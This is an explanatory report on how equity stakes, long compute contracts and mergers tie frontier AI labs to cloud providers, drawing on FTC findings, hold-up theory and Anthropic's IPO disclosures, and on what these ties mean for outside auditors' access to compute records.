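# Vertical integration between frontier AI labs and cloud providers, and what it does to outside audit access

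## Frontier labs, cloud providers and the ways they are tied

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Training such a model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. Most labs rent at least part of theirs from a cloud provider, a firm that owns or operates data centres and supplies computing capacity to customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest cloud providers, and all three hold shares in labs that rent from them. Google also runs its own frontier lab, and the rocket company SpaceX has run one since February 2026.

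These ties can make it easier or harder for an outside auditor to check what a lab does. An outside auditor here is an assessor, independent of the lab and its provider, who checks the lab's claims against non-public information. For example, an auditor could compare a lab's statement of how much compute it used to train a model with the provider's records of which chips ran, for whom and for how long. If the lab owns the chips, the company under audit holds all of these records. If the provider owns part of the lab, a second company holds the records, but it stands to lose money when an audit goes badly. Integration can also make access simpler, because a firm that runs the whole operation can open all of it to an auditor with a single decision, while a lab that rents chips may need its provider's consent.

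### What a training run needs

A training run is one continuous use of many chips to produce or improve a model. Engineers split the work across thousands of specialised chips, which calculate in parallel and constantly exchange results. According to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, the cloud provider supplies the chips, the building, fast networks inside it and sometimes between buildings, cooling, and a great deal of electricity. Software also ties labs to particular chips, because programs written for one maker's chips do not necessarily run on another's. The widely used platform CUDA, for example, works only with Nvidia chips. At the time of the report, a lab could use chips designed by Amazon, Google or Microsoft only by renting them through the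 designer's own cloud.

Labs and cloud providers both spend heavily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in one quarter of 2024, nearly all of it on cloud and AI. In a document that FTC staff obtained, one provider wrote that the quality of AI results was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources". A lab that believes this wants more capacity than its sales can pay for, and a provider that has built capacity for one lab wants to be sure the lab will survive to use it.

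### Ownership and what resembles it

Vertical integration means that one firm owns two successive stages of production, here the supply of compute and the training of models. Legal title is a weak test of ownership, because a contract can transfer almost any particular right over an asset. Economists who study the boundaries of firms instead look at who holds residual control rights, the right to decide how an asset is used when the contract doesn't specify.

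A lab might rent 50,000 chips for three years under a contract that fixes the price, start date and permitted downtime but doesn't mention meters. If an auditor asks in the second year to attach a meter to the machines, the data centre's owner can refuse. If the lab owns the data centre, the lab decides. Vertical integration means that the same management has the final say over both the data centre and the model. A provider could own a third of a lab and receive most of its spending without being vertically integrated with it, as long as the lab's own board still decides about the models.

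Exclusivity, tying and circular financing are often mistaken for vertical integration. Exclusivity is a promise to deal with only one partner. From 2019, OpenAI ran its work solely on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but it owned no part of Azure, and the two companies later negotiated an end to the exclusivity. Tying means selling a customer one product only if they also take another. A cloud provider would be tying if it rented scarce chips only to labs that also sold their models through its marketplace.

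Circular financing is a supplier's investment that returns to it as sales. If a provider invests $4 billion in a lab and the lab commits to spending $4 billion on that provider's cloud, the cash comes back as revenue over the following years. The provider's real outlay is the cost of building and running the servers, and it keeps the shares. In effect, the lab pays for compute with equity. Suppliers can do something similar with debt. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that $42 billion of notes from the chip designer Broadcom cover Anthropic's chip rent, with interest that compounds instead of falling due in cash. A lab financed in these ways may depend heavily on its supplier, but the financing doesn't give the lab final say over the machines or the supplier final say over the models.

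### Three forms of tie

Current arrangements take three forms, depending on who makes that final decision and whether anything beyond a supply contract links the lab and the cloud provider.

The tie is closest when the lab and the cloud provider are one company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million. Google DeepMind now builds the Gemini models on Google's own chips, while Google's cloud business rents machines to others. SpaceX joined this group in February 2026 by taking over xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion.

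In a tied partnership, the firms stay separate but are linked by equity, long spending commitments or control rights in addition to a supply contract. The oldest is between Microsoft and OpenAI. It began with a $1 billion investment in 2019, according to the Argentine newspaper Ámbito (*Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*). A restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with roughly 27% of OpenAI, a share that has since fallen.

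Anthropic has two such partners of similar weight, Amazon and Google. When its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus figures in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neither holding carries a vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, a trust with financially disinterested trustees elects a majority of the board. Through a joint company, the seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

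Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into shares, and full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6%. The notes convert only while its stake stays at or below 12%, a limit Amazon can waive but did not waive for the share sale. Its reported stake of 14.6% is already above 12%, presumably because the limit and the reported figure count shares differently.

Amazon has also backed Anthropic's main rival, committing $50 billion to OpenAI in February 2026. It would pay $15 billion at once and the rest on conditions that reportedly include a stock-market listing or a technical milestone. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI* reports a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, so the first payment would buy a little under 2% of OpenAI. In return, OpenAI agreed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon's cloud became the only outside distributor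 of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents.

An arm's-length contract is a supply contract with no ownership link or special rights between the parties. The most likely examples come from the newer specialist clouds, which mainly rent out AI chips. The Straits Times' *Anthropic seals $44 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (the headline sum is in Singapore dollars) reports a US$35 billion contract with Lambda for capacity in Texas and a US$45 billion contract with Nscale for capacity in West Virginia. No ownership stake is reported between Anthropic and either cloud.

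Nvidia appears in almost all of the indirect equity links. It has invested in Lambda and Nscale, bought Anthropic shares alongside the public offering, and will reportedly hold the lease on the Texas data centre. A shared minority shareholder is a much weaker tie than a direct stake, so the two contracts still belong in the arm's-length group. But an auditor who wanted a record from a party with no interest in Anthropic's success would have to check who Lambda's backers are.

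| Provider and lab | Form | Ownership link, late 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Google DeepMind | One firm | Full ownership | 2014 |
| SpaceX and xAI | One firm | Full ownership | February 2026 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Tied partnership | About 27% in October 2025, lower since | 2019 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Tied partnership | 14.6%, non-voting | 2023 |
| Google and Anthropic | Tied partnership | 13.4%, non-voting | 2023 |
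| Amazon and OpenAI | Tied partnership | $15 billion at once, $35 billion conditional | February 2026 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Tied partnership | Shareholder; bought more in November 2026 | By 2026 |
| Lambda and Anthropic | Arm's-length contract | None direct; Nvidia has invested in both | 2026 |
| Nscale and Anthropic | Arm's-length contract | None direct; Nvidia has invested in both | 2026 |

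### Cases that strain the sorting

SpaceX trains its own models and rents chips to competitors. Its stock-market prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at SpaceX's Memphis data centres, Colossus and Colossus II, while SpaceX trained Grok 5 at Colossus II. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* puts the capacity at about 325,000 Nvidia chips and reports that Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data. Google, which has its own data centres and lab, also rents from SpaceX, at $920 million a month from October 2026 according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. The same article says Colossus reportedly used less than half its capacity in 2025, before the merger.

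This report classifies relationships rather than companies, because one company can be tied to different labs in different ways. SpaceX and xAI are one firm. SpaceX and Anthropic are at arm's length, because either can end their supply contract at short notice.

That label can mislead an auditor in two ways, though. SpaceX competes directly with Anthropic, so Anthropic has reason to hide details of its work that it might show a neutral host. SpaceX also has a strong financial interest in keeping Anthropic as a customer. Tesla Mag calculates that at the prospectus price Anthropic's rent comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, about 25% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The arrangement has grown since, and by October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX compute, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. SpaceX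 may therefore be no more willing to embarrass Anthropic than a shareholder would be.

A lab that leases and runs a data centre is harder to classify. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, lists among the commitments around Anthropic a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts at TeraWulf's Kentucky campus, for delivery in 2027 and 2028. It also describes a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them back to Anthropic, with about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of which Broadcom guarantees. Third parties can evidently now buy chips that labs could once use only through Google's cloud. The land, building and chips a lab uses may therefore each belong to a different outside owner.

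The residual-rights test still applies here. If the lab staffs the site, chooses which jobs run and keeps the logs, then for two decades it decides nearly everything the leases leave open, and an auditor can treat the lab and its data centre as one firm. The owners regain control only when the leases end or the lab stops paying. If a specialist operator runs the site for the lab, the operator keeps the logs and the arrangement is closer to ordinary renting. Auditors therefore need to find out who operates the machines, which is seldom clear from the headline of a lease announcement.

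Amazon is the clearest example of a provider with money in competing labs, since it holds shares in Anthropic, has put billions into OpenAI and sells its own Nova models that compete with both. Similarly, Microsoft is a major shareholder of OpenAI, and Anthropic names it among its investors and suppliers. One company can now hold compute records for two rivals and shares in both, which a list of separate partnerships would not show. Each lab will want strict secrecy from such a provider, and that secrecy can also shut out an auditor. But the provider has less reason to protect either lab than an investor in only one lab would.

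### What the FTC staff found

The FTC staff study is the best evidence on what these partnerships contain, because the companies were required to answer. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency compel a firm to answer written questions without a specific law-enforcement purpose. In January 2024 the Commission sent orders to Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked for the agreements and the strategic reasoning behind them, any governance rights and the topics of regular meetings, the firms' analyses of competition, and whatever they had given other governments in similar inquiries. The firms supplied information through September 2024, and staff published the study in January 2025.

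The study covers three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Staff blacked out or combined many details to protect trade secrets, so a typical finding applies to "at least one" partnership, and readers often cannot tell which. Staff took no position on whether anyone had broken the law. The orders were about competition, and none of their five headings concerned outside auditors.

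The FTC staff found that the providers had significant equity stakes and rights to a share of revenue. According to press reports and company statements, Microsoft's investment was $13.75 billion, Amazon's $8 billion and Google's $2.55 billion. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic had no voting rights. Some of the firms' internal documents treated the provider buying the lab outright as a possibility, while others showed less interest in it.

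The findings on control are more modest. At least one partnership let the provider's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Staff added that the use of these rights and their potential to affect a lab's daily work varied. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024 but still expected to receive information from OpenAI and hold regular meetings. One director had earlier sat on both companies' boards for over three years. This influence falls well short of residual control over a lab's models, and the staff did not describe it as control of that kind.

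Azure was OpenAI's only cloud, and Microsoft had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the provider's cloud, or offer its direct customers a substantially better one. Staff call this parity. Several partnerships also limited labs' freedom to pass benefits on to rival clouds.

All three deals came with commitments by the lab to spend heavily on the provider's services. The documents cast some doubt on one company's statement to the press that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract. One provider listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another judged that it risked little even if the lab failed, because it could resell the machines or use them itself. These documents show how executives thought about the deals, but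 not that either contract depended legally on the other.

Two of the FTC's commissioners accepted only part of the report. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, which Andrew Ferguson joined, dissented from the section on possible effects, which covers access to compute, the cost of switching provider and the sensitive information that providers receive. She called the evidence "snapshots" of the partnerships and wrote that it gave a more detailed understanding of them than anyone had had before. The description of the contracts, which matters most for auditors, therefore drew much less dispute than the inferences about competition.

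### What has changed since

These descriptions soon went out of date. Microsoft's exclusivity with OpenAI weakened first, as OpenAI came to need more compute than Microsoft could supply. OpenAI joined Oracle and SoftBank in Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, and in November 2025 it signed a $38 billion compute agreement with Amazon. The October 2025 restructuring turned OpenAI's commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the limit on investors' profits, so the $92 billion ceiling on Microsoft's share that the FTC staff cited no longer applies.

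The companies rewrote their contract again in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) listed the new terms:

- Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot, and chooses not to, support what they need.
- OpenAI may serve all its products to customers through any cloud.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
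- OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and Microsoft stops paying a share to OpenAI.

Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft at a rate of 20%. The payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, a system that rivals or exceeds human intelligence, so Microsoft does not have to judge that question to know what it is owed. The financial link remains large. Ámbito reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, nearly 11% of the total.

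Amazon's and Google's equity in Anthropic has grown instead. Amazon's investment has risen from the $8 billion in the FTC staff's figures to about $18 billion, and Google's from $2.55 billion to about $33 billion, including $10 billion of shares it bought alongside the public offering. Lichtenberg values the two holdings at about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. Amazon and Google have already recorded much of the gain in their accounts, so a finding that damaged Anthropic's reputation would now affect the reported profits of its two largest investors.

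Anthropic warned in the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors, and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". The cloud providers also gain some insight into its pricing and operations. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened the study, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

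The labs have more suppliers than they had in 2024, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic uses only one cloud provider. Leaving a provider is still difficult, however. Anthropic told investors that moving its workloads to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming" and could make its use of compute less efficient.

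## Hold-up and the contracts that answer it

Anthropic's suppliers have some power over it because its workloads are hard to move. Once a lab has rewritten its software for one provider's chips, the provider can ask for a higher price, and the lab may pay because leaving would cost more. Economists call it hold-up when one party reopens terms after its partner has made an investment that is worth less elsewhere. Providers face the same risk when they build a site around one lab.

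Economists usually explain long contracts, mergers and shareholdings between trading partners as ways to protect investments that would be worth much less with another partner. If that explanation applies here, labs and cloud providers will stay tied together for as long as their chips, sites and software suit only each other. If the ties have another cause, such as a temporary shortage of chips, they may loosen within a few years. The cause therefore matters to auditors who rely on a provider's records.

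### Four steps in the theory

Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist because using a market has costs, including those of finding out prices and negotiating a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many such contracts with one, under which employees follow directions within agreed limits. But managers make more mistakes as they take on more, so a firm grows only until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying from outside. On this reasoning, a lab should own its data centres if running them costs less than finding, negotiating with and supervising a provider. Coase said little about which transactions are expensive to leave to the market.

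In *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975) and *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Oliver Williamson assumed that people cannot foresee everything and that some will take advantage of a partner when they can. Every long contract is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out some events that turn out to matter. These gaps do little harm when both sides can easily find another partner, but much more when an investment has high asset specificity, meaning that it would lose much of its value if moved to another partner or use. A lab can collect offers from several clouds before signing, but after two years of writing software for one cloud's chips, it faces a single seller. Williamson called this change the fundamental transformation. He expected firms to move from spot purchases to long contracts, and then to common ownership, as specificity rose.

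*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), by Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, uses the quasi-rent to measure how much money is at stake. A quasi-rent is the amount an investment earns, once made, above what it would earn in its next-best use. In their example, a printer runs a press for a publisher at $5,500 a day, and the next-best customer would pay $3,500. By threatening to leave, the publisher could push the price down by up to $2,000 a day. Klein, Crawford and Alchian thought that a good reputation or a detailed contract would often prevent this. But as the sum at stake grew, they expected contracts to become more expensive relative to ownership, and firms to merge.

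If merging cures opportunism, it is hard to see why the whole economy doesn't merge. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that a merger leaves people as self-interested as before and changes only who holds the residual control rights, and so who can deny whom the use of an asset. The owner's stronger bargaining position lets it keep more of the return on its own effort, so it invests more, while the party that gave up ownership invests less. Grossman and Hart concluded that the side whose effort matters more should own the asset. In their insurance example, an agent who owns the client list has more reason to look for clients who will stay, because the insurer cannot take the list away.

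### A worked example

In this invented example, a lab spends $2 billion adapting its software to a cloud provider's chips. A training run on those chips will be worth $10 billion to the lab, and the agreed rent is $6 billion, so the lab expects a profit of $2 billion. If it switched providers after adapting its software, the run would bring in only $1 billion after paying the new provider. The original provider has spent $5 billion on a site that other customers would rent for $4 billion. At the agreed rent, it expects a profit of $1 billion.

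Once the lab and the provider have spent the money, neither can recover it by leaving. The lab is better off staying at any rent below $9 billion, because it then keeps more than the $1 billion it would get elsewhere. The provider is better off keeping the lab at any rent above $4 billion. Unless something enforces the agreed rent, it can end up anywhere between $4 billion and $9 billion.

| Rent | Lab's profit | Provider's profit |
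|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $4 billion | −$1 billion |
| $5 billion | $3 billion | 0 |
| $6 billion (agreed) | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| $8 billion | 0 | $3 billion |
| $9 billion | −$1 billion | $4 billion |

The lab loses money at any rent above $8 billion and the provider at any rent below $5 billion, but each would accept some loss because leaving would be worse. The range of rents both would accept is $5 billion wide, which is the sum of their quasi-rents, the amounts each gains by staying in the deal. At the agreed rent, the lab gets $4 billion by staying and $1 billion by leaving, so the provider can try to capture $3 billion. The provider gets $6 billion by keeping the lab and $4 billion by replacing it, so the lab can try to capture $2 billion.

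The two profits add up to $3 billion in every row, because hold-up only moves money between the firms. But a lab that expects to pay $9 billion won't adapt its software, so the whole $3 billion is lost.

Even splitting the difference discourages investment. If the firms settled on the middle of the range, the rent would be $6.5 billion and each would make $1.5 billion. Suppose another $1 billion of engineering would raise the value of the run by $1.6 billion, but only on these chips. The highest rent the lab would accept would also rise by $1.6 billion, so the rent they settled on would rise by half that, $0.8 billion. The lab would get back only $0.8 billion for the $1 billion it spent, so it would not do the work.

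### How a contract, a stake or a merger changes the result

An enforceable contract that fixes the rent at $6 billion leaves no range to bargain over. The lab keeps the full $1.6 billion from its extra engineering, so it does the work. But the contract protects the lab only on the terms it covers. If it sets no deadline for replacing failed chips, the provider can delay repairs until the lab pays more. The lab also takes on a new risk. If the model disappoints and the run is worth only $3 billion, the lab still owes $6 billion and loses $5 billion in all.

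A provider's equity stake mainly protects the lab, and only partly. Suppose the provider owns 20% of the lab, without votes. Each extra dollar of rent now costs it 20 cents in the value of its shares, so raising the rent from $6 billion to $9 billion gains it $2.4 billion instead of $3 billion. The stake also weakens the provider's threat to replace the lab, because the provider's shares would lose value if the lab left. The provider would now accept a rent as low as $2.75 billion, which widens the range of possible rents. A provider with enough votes could stop the lab from leaving, but Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes.

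After a merger, the rent is a transfer between two departments, so its level doesn't change the combined profit of $3 billion. The drawback that Grossman and Hart identified affects other decisions. Suppose the provider's staff could improve the cooling for $300 million, making the site worth $500 million more to any tenant. An independent provider would do it because it could charge any tenant for the improvement. If the lab has bought the site, the lab owns the improvement as soon as the staff finish it, so they will make the effort only if the lab can see and reward it.

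If the provider buys the lab instead, the lab's researchers are in the weaker position, but they can resign, and the provider cannot own their skills. Oliver Hart and John Moore built this point into the theory in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). It may be one reason why cloud providers have taken large minority holdings in labs more often than they have bought them outright.

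### Which investments are specific

Custom chips are the clearest case. A lab has to fit its software separately to Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. Richard Werner, a lawyer who compares the OpenAI–Microsoft and Anthropic–Amazon deals in BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), points out that training depends on a close fit between the model's design, the training software, the compilers that translate code for the chip, and the chip itself. Moving a family of models to another chip takes significant engineering and may reduce performance. Running a finished model for customers involves the same problem to a lesser extent. Werner adds that technical dependence remains even after firms renegotiate their legal rights.

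Custom chips also create a risk for their owners. Andrew Giudici of the credit-rating agency KBRA says TPUs are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's processors because they suit a narrower group of users (UA.News, *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, 2026).

A site can be specific to one customer in two ways. A hall laid out for one lab's machines may need rebuilding for the next tenant. An ordinary hall can still be what Williamson called a dedicated asset, capacity that a supplier would not have built without one large customer and cannot fill quickly if that customer leaves. Amazon's Rainier campus, which Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes as dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models, is probably specific in both ways to some degree. The same is probably true of the sites in Texas and New York that Anthropic and the cloud company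 Fluidstack announced in November 2025. Liberal.gr's *Anthropic* reports a commitment of $50 billion and says Anthropic described the facilities as custom-built for its own work.

Power connections are expensive and impossible to move. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. If a lab pays for a connection on leased land, the landlord can later let the connected site to a competitor.

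Engineers' knowledge is specific too. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its software for spreading work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips took "years of significant investment" (reported in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Engineers who know Trainium's quirks are worth most to a firm that uses it, and Amazon gains from what they learn about it.

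When ordinary compute contracts expire, the parties face a bargaining range like the one in the invented example. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that operators rarely move a rack of chips once it is installed, so the renewal is about the price of an hour of compute. The owner's alternative, leaving a powered rack idle, sets the floor, and the buyer's cost of producing the hour itself sets the ceiling. The specialist cloud CoreWeave had more to fear from hold-up than its main customer, Microsoft, did. Microsoft supplied 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and also appears on CoreWeave's own list of competitors. By the first half of 2026, the top customer's share had fallen to 40%.

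### What Anthropic agreed to

The prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026 gives the most detailed public account of such contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the terms for each supplier. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the minimum for Google rose from $114.5 billion in the first version to $121.3 billion in the amendment of 2 November.

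| Supplier | Chips | Anthropic's commitment | End of term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Google commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Same kind of breach, or Microsoft fails to deliver a block of capacity |
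| Broadcom | TPUs (leased) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Unfixed breach, or missed delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Unfixed breach or missed delivery; either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure its lease in time |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, once fixed periods end in early 2027 |

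The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft fit hold-up theory. Anthropic owes them "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus quoted in Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. In the invented example, a clause like this stops the lab from pushing the rent down towards $4 billion once the provider has built the site.

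The known terms protect Anthropic much less clearly than they protect Amazon and Google. Anthropic can leave only after a serious, unrepaired breach, and a provider can be unhelpful without committing one. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". The reported clauses also set total spending but not the price of a chip-hour, so if a provider could raise that price, Anthropic's minimum spending would buy fewer chip-hours.

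Anthropic's own customers have made no such promises. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has accepted the risk that demand will fall, which was the drawback of a long contract in the invented example.

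These minimums also affect what a provider stands to lose from an audit. If an auditor's finding drives away some of a lab's customers, the provider is still owed its minimum for as long as the lab can pay, but its shares in the lab would lose value at once.

The financing that comes with the contracts ties the firms more closely together. Williamson described how trading partners give each other "hostages", things of value that they lose if the relationship breaks down. Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion of further financing in steps of $5 billion, each available when Anthropic reaches a milestone in its use of Amazon's computing capacity. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of interest-free notes. Zinner reports that when these fall due, Amazon can choose to deduct the money from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

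Resale gives the clouds another hold over Anthropic. Customers of the three big clouds can buy Claude through their existing accounts, and Hindustan Times reports that these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A provider in a dispute over compute could pressure Anthropic by promoting a rival model, but the threat is limited because the provider would lose its fee on the Claude sales it gave up.

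Microsoft's deal with OpenAI gave it a different kind of security. Werner observes that Microsoft obtained rights to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, while Amazon has no comparable rights over Claude. If OpenAI moved all its computing elsewhere, Microsoft would still have its licence to the models.

#### The SpaceX exit clause

The SpaceX contract is far looser. According to SpaceX's own stock-market filing, in the passage that Willison reproduces, either party could end the agreements "upon 90 days' notice". Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote on X that this mutual right to cancel follows a 180-day lease, according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). Anthropic's later prospectus covers a larger set of agreements, with fixed periods that end in January and March 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX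 por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the earliest exits would fall around the end of April and the end of June 2027. Anthropic would therefore pay the full $120.5 billion only if neither party cancels.

Low asset specificity would explain such a loose contract. Anthropic's software already runs on Nvidia chips, other labs could use the machines, and SpaceX built Colossus 1 to train its own Grok models. SpaceX relies on Anthropic for a large part of its revenue, but this does not expose it to hold-up if it can find another customer at a similar price. Musk has said SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back.

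The chips alone cannot explain the pattern. Nscale, Lambda and Microsoft also supply Nvidia chips, and their contracts run to 2033 or 2034 and are hard to terminate. The contracts may differ because much of SpaceX's capacity already existed, while Nscale and Lambda have to build or lease sites for Anthropic, which Williamson would call dedicated assets. Lenders would also want a long contract before financing a new site, even if no one feared hold-up.

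### Evidence from coal and car bodies

Economists have tested the theory mostly on older industries. In one of the best-known studies, *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987), Paul Joskow examined whether nearly 300 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities ran longer where the two sides would find it harder to replace each other. Contracts were a decade or more longer for power stations beside a mine, where the station and the mine each had only one practical trading partner. They were also longer for western utilities, which had fewer transport routes and more varied coal than eastern ones, and for very large annual orders, which are hard to replace at short notice.

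Joskow's results support the part of the theory that matters most for AI labs. Most utilities signed contracts instead of buying mines, so long contracts seem to have been good enough protection even for quite specific assets. However, he measured the length of contracts, and his data did not include hold-up itself. The same pattern would have appeared if mine owners had needed 30-year contracts to obtain loans.

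Anthropic's contracts fit Joskow's pattern only loosely. The longest of the seven is with Amazon, which supplies custom chips and a dedicated campus, and the easiest to leave is with SpaceX, which supplies standard chips in buildings it built for its own use. But Lambda's contract for standard chips runs longer than Google's for custom ones. Seven contracts signed by one customer in one year are limited evidence.

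General Motors and Fisher Body are the most famous case of hold-up, though economists still dispute what happened. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years at cost plus 17.6%, and it bought 60% of Fisher's shares. Demand for closed cars then rose much faster than expected, which made the price formula very generous to Fisher. According to Klein, Crawford and Alchian's 1978 paper, Fisher also refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926.

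In 2000 the *Journal of Law and Economics* published three papers disputing this account. Coase found no sign in the records that Fisher had held up General Motors, and noted that Fisher had built plants near those of its customer. Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber argued that the two firms had trusted each other and merged to coordinate production better. Robert Freeland argued that the merger instead increased the bargaining power of the Fisher brothers, whose skills General Motors needed and could not own. Klein replied that the real dispute was over a new body plant at Flint, and that demand had risen so much that both sides could no longer be relied on to keep to the contract.

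Coase long doubted that assets specialised to one trading partner usually lead to mergers. He pointed to A. O. Smith, which made car frames for General Motors for decades with highly specialised equipment and remained independent. If he was right, tied partnerships such as Amazon's with Anthropic could last a long time without a merger.

The Fisher case also shows the risk of inferring motives from a contract. The firms had a ten-year contract and a majority shareholding, yet historians with access to the archives disagree about why they merged. The documents the FTC obtained are the only comparable material on Amazon and Anthropic's deals held outside the two companies.

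### How exposed are the two sides?

Providers might face little hold-up if they can lease the chips to someone else. One provider in the FTC staff's study expected to do this if its lab failed. If other customers would pay $5.8 billion for the site in the invented example, the provider could lose at most $200 million of rent and would hardly need a minimum. This objection is strong for Nvidia chips, at least while demand is high.

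This argument has less force for TPUs. Broadcom has agreed to compensate the lenders on one $63 billion equipment purchase if Anthropic stops paying rent and the chips then sell for too little. UA.News reports that Broadcom would cover the gap between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. If $40 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion. The most it could owe is about $43 billion. Lenders would have little need for this guarantee if they were confident of reletting the chips at a good price.

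The guarantee may, however, reflect the risk of an industry-wide slump rather than the specificity of the chips. Seligson and Barbuscia, in *Bond traders agonise over $70 bn of shadow credit backstops*, explain that if a lab stops paying, the lenders' vehicle usually leases the chips to another customer or sells them, and the guarantor then covers any shortfall. A lab as large as Anthropic would probably fail only in a slump that also hit its rivals, when even completely standard chips would be hard to lease.

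The lab is protected by having other suppliers, not by the provider's ability to rent the chips to someone else. In the invented example, if switching left the lab $3 billion instead of $1 billion, the highest rent it would accept would fall from $9 billion to $7 billion, and at that rent it would still make $1 billion. Once switching is worth at least the $2 billion that the lab sank into software, the provider can't push the lab into a loss by renegotiating the rent.

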